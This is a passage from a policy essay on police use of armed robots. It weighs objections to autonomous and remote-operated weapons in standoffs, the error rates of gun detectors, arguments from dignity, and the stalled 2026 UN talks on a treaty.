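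There may be nobody to blame when an autonomous robot kills someone by mistake, but the same can be true when an officer reasonably mistakes a replica for a gun, as may have happened in Fremont. The family can at least ask the officer what he saw and why he fired, and investigators can test his answer. With an autonomous robot, they would get a log and perhaps an engineer's opinion about why the software gave the man a high threat score.

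### What police have to judge before they fire

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues in *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* (2016) that engineers can already build a machine that aims and fires a gun fairly accurately, but that the hard part is knowing when to fire. Police have to judge whether a person is able to hurt someone and intends to, whether force is necessary, and how much would be proportionate.

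Suppose a man comes out of his house three hours into a standoff, holding a pistol by the barrel with his arm stretched out to the side. He could kill someone, but he is almost certainly giving up. Software that recognizes pistols would correctly judge that he could kill, but the decision to shoot should depend only on whether he is giving up.

Engineers would also have to choose which rules to build in. Asaro thinks a robot that perfectly followed the rules most American police work under would be "downright scary," because those rules fall short of international standards. Today's police record would be too low a standard for judging the robot's. He adds that a flawless robot could still reproduce racism if police sent it wherever past records showed the most calls and arrests. The robot would then make more arrests there, which would seem to justify sending more robots.

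Software that looks for guns is already in use, and its mistakes show that where police use it matters a lot. In January 2025, a gun-detection system at a Nashville high school failed to spot the pistol of a student who killed a classmate. The school district blamed the shooter's position relative to the cameras. That October, the same company's software mistook a teenager's bag of chips for a gun at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, and armed officers handcuffed him. Staff had reviewed and canceled the alert, but the principal didn't know and reported it anyway. Doubts about Jean Charles de Menezes likewise never reached the officers who shot him.

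In an invented example, a detector spots 95% of guns and gives a false alarm for 2% of people without one. In standoffs where 80% of suspects have a gun, about 99.5% of its alarms would be correct. On a street where one person in a hundred has a gun, only about a third would be correct. Good results in standoffs would therefore not justify using the same software on patrol. Even in a standoff, a correct alarm shows only that the suspect has a gun, which police usually know already.

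Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) applies the UN standards on police force to autonomous weapons. It argues that these weapons would miss cues such as tone of voice and facial expression, and that a frightened person might not know how to behave in front of a machine, which could then mistake his fear for a threat. Human Rights Watch also doubts that such a machine could persuade a person to surrender, which police must normally try to do before killing him.

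Some of these claims are predictions about technology, and it has become risky to argue that software will never do something. A human negotiator could also keep talking through the robot while software controlled only the rifle. A better argument is that police must judge each person by what he is about to do, and a mistaken killing is irreversible.

Christof Heyns, the UN expert whose principles on the use of force apply to police everywhere, thought autonomous weapons were worse in policing than in war. Soldiers may attack enemy soldiers because of what they are. Software may one day recognize a tank by its heat and shape, so Simpson and Müller can plausibly suggest machines that attack armored vehicles crossing a border. No shape or heat pattern identifies a person whom police may kill. Police also have a duty to protect the public, including the suspect. Heyns concluded that weapons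 without meaningful human control should have no role in law enforcement.

### The hostage and the half second

The strongest case for letting a robot fire without an operator in a standoff is narrow. Suppose a man has killed one hostage and is holding a pistol near another. He can turn it and fire in about half a second. The operator would take longer than that because the video is delayed and she needs time to react, while software could fire almost at once. The commander has authorized a shot if the man points the pistol at the hostage again, and the software only checks whether he has.

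In this case, people have already chosen the target and judged that killing him may be necessary. They have made most of the judgments Asaro discusses, and the software decides only when to fire. If a person would fire too late to save the hostage, it seems hard to insist that a person control the timing.

A standoff can last for hours, and the man will wave his hands while he talks. Suppose he moves the pistol near the hostage 50 times without meaning to fire, and the software misreads 2% of those movements as an attempt to fire. The chance that it shoots him by mistake is about 64%. If it misreads only one movement in a thousand, the chance falls to about 5%. Police could reduce the danger by switching the software on only for the last minute of a countdown, when they expect him to fire. This would delegate much less to the software than sending in a robot to end the standoff by itself,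 but the robot would still be an autonomous weapon while the software was on.

### Dignity

Some critics would object to an autonomous killing even if the machine got every decision right. Heyns told the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 that "machines lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death. A person who kills has to face what he is doing and may hesitate, while a machine follows its program. Human Rights Watch also argues that the software reduces its target to data points, in a way its developers chose long before anyone knew who the target would be.

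Simpson and Müller expect the feeling that autonomous weapons are disrespectful to fade, because what counts as an insult depends partly on convention, and conventions change. People disliked supermarket self-checkouts at first and then got used to them. Soldiers no longer regard artillery as more disrespectful than killing face to face. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, goes further and argues that there is no real difference in respect between autonomous weapons and weapons that armies already accept.

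That reply is reasonable for war, where armies shell people they can't see, but less convincing for police, who may not shell anyone. When the California court upheld Ceballos's conviction, it said that a person who is present may realize that deadly force isn't needed, but that "deadly mechanical devices are without mercy or discretion." One concern here is that the device will kill people it shouldn't, which better software might prevent. The other is that nobody is there to show mercy even when killing would be lawful. Police sometimes hold their fire when the law would let them shoot, as SWAT teams did in hundreds of the operations that Klinger and Rojek surveyed. Engineers could program a robot to hold back more often, but somebody would have to decide in advance how often, without knowing the people involved.

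It is uncertain how much weight this argument about dignity deserves. A hostage would probably care more about a rescuer's aim than about whether the rescuer feels the gravity of killing. The suspect's dignity is at stake, but even he might prefer the machine if it made fewer mistakes.

### Which objections reach a remote-operated robot

One objection to robots that decide to kill is that they leave a responsibility gap, with no one responsible for the death. This doesn't apply to a remote-operated robot, because a person chose the target and fired, though there may be too many people to blame and too little evidence against each. The objection that no one weighed the value of the victim's life also doesn't apply, provided the operator could see him and had time to think. If she only approves what the software proposes, that objection gets stronger the less time she has to decide.

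Asaro's objection reaches it partly. An operator can judge a man's intentions, but less well than a calm officer in the room could.

The worry that people won't know how to behave in front of a machine applies fully to remote-operated robots. Someone facing one can't tell whether a person is watching, whether it can hear him or how to surrender to it. Police can fix much of this by having an officer tell him through the robot exactly what to do. Human Rights Watch also warns that autonomous weapons would frighten people away from demonstrations. An armed robot with an operator would do the same, since nobody in the crowd could see the operator.

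Simpson and Müller's test of fair risk applies to both kinds of robot, as they point out themselves.

### Would one lead to the other?

People who accept that remote-operated robots avoid the most serious objections to autonomous ones may still oppose them as a step toward autonomy. The step could be small, since a department that owns an armed robot might need only a software update to let it select targets. The department would already have trained officers, a written policy and some experience of killing from a distance.

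The fear of autonomous weapons counts against remote-operated robots only if allowing those robots makes autonomous ones more likely. Armies are paying for most of the research, and American police have often acquired military equipment, so police may get autonomous weapons either way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that police will use them within 20 years if legislators forbid arming robots today, and a 30% chance if they don't. The ban would then reduce the risk by only 10 percentage points, which legislators would have to weigh against the people whom remote-operated weapons might save. If those weapons save about one officer a decade, even a small increase in the risk of something much worse could outweigh that benefit.

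Legislators could stop the slide toward autonomous killing more directly by letting police use armed robots only if a person chooses each target and fires. Engineers could support the rule by wiring the trigger to a switch that no software can operate. A robot that lost its signal then couldn't shoot. A later legislature could change the rule after a massacre in which an operator was too slow, but it could repeal a complete ban just as easily.

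A gradual shift from judging the software's proposals to merely approving them would be harder to prevent, because an officer would still press the button. Human Rights Watch suggests that real control would require operators who understand the system and can intervene, as well as limits on where and for how long it runs. Police could also test operators by including wrong proposals in training and counting how many they reject. Operators who approve nearly all of them are leaving the decisions to the software.

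### Late 2026

Humans still pilot the armed machines in recent disputes over police robots, including the explosive drones in Haiti and the drones that Campus Guardian Angel planned to test in American schools. Companies also sell police and schools software that scans video for weapons. Combining this software with an armed machine would not require a new invention, and some legislators want to act before anyone does it. Atlanta's proposed H.A.L.T. Act targets such machines, and the Massachusetts bill would also prohibit using them on a person.

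International talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. Since 2014, governments have held them mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons in war. Human Rights Watch counted at least 129 countries in favor of a binding treaty by 2025, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted governments to start negotiating one by the end of 2026.

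The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiations, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to one. But the 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary rules and that Russia argued the existing law of war was enough.

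The members agreed instead that a group of experts would "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and left the question of whether it would be binding until the end. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026).

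Even a binding protocol might not cover police, because the convention applies to armed conflicts and excludes riots and isolated acts of violence, which would include nearly every standoff. Bans on weapons in war often don't apply to police. Governments may not use tear gas as a method of warfare, but their police may use it on crowds. An 1899 declaration forbids the use in war of bullets that expand inside the body, but many American police officers carry them.

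Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that covers police as well as armies and bans autonomous weapons that target people. It would prefer to see the treaty negotiated in a forum where states decide by vote. Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that the UN General Assembly could consider human rights more fully than the Geneva talks, which had kept mainly to the law of war. At least two dozen countries that had not joined the convention behind the Geneva talks attended the General Assembly's meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2025.

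The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, wrote in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against people at an assembly. American courts don't enforce the committee's opinions, and this one doesn't cover a standoff with a man barricaded in his house.
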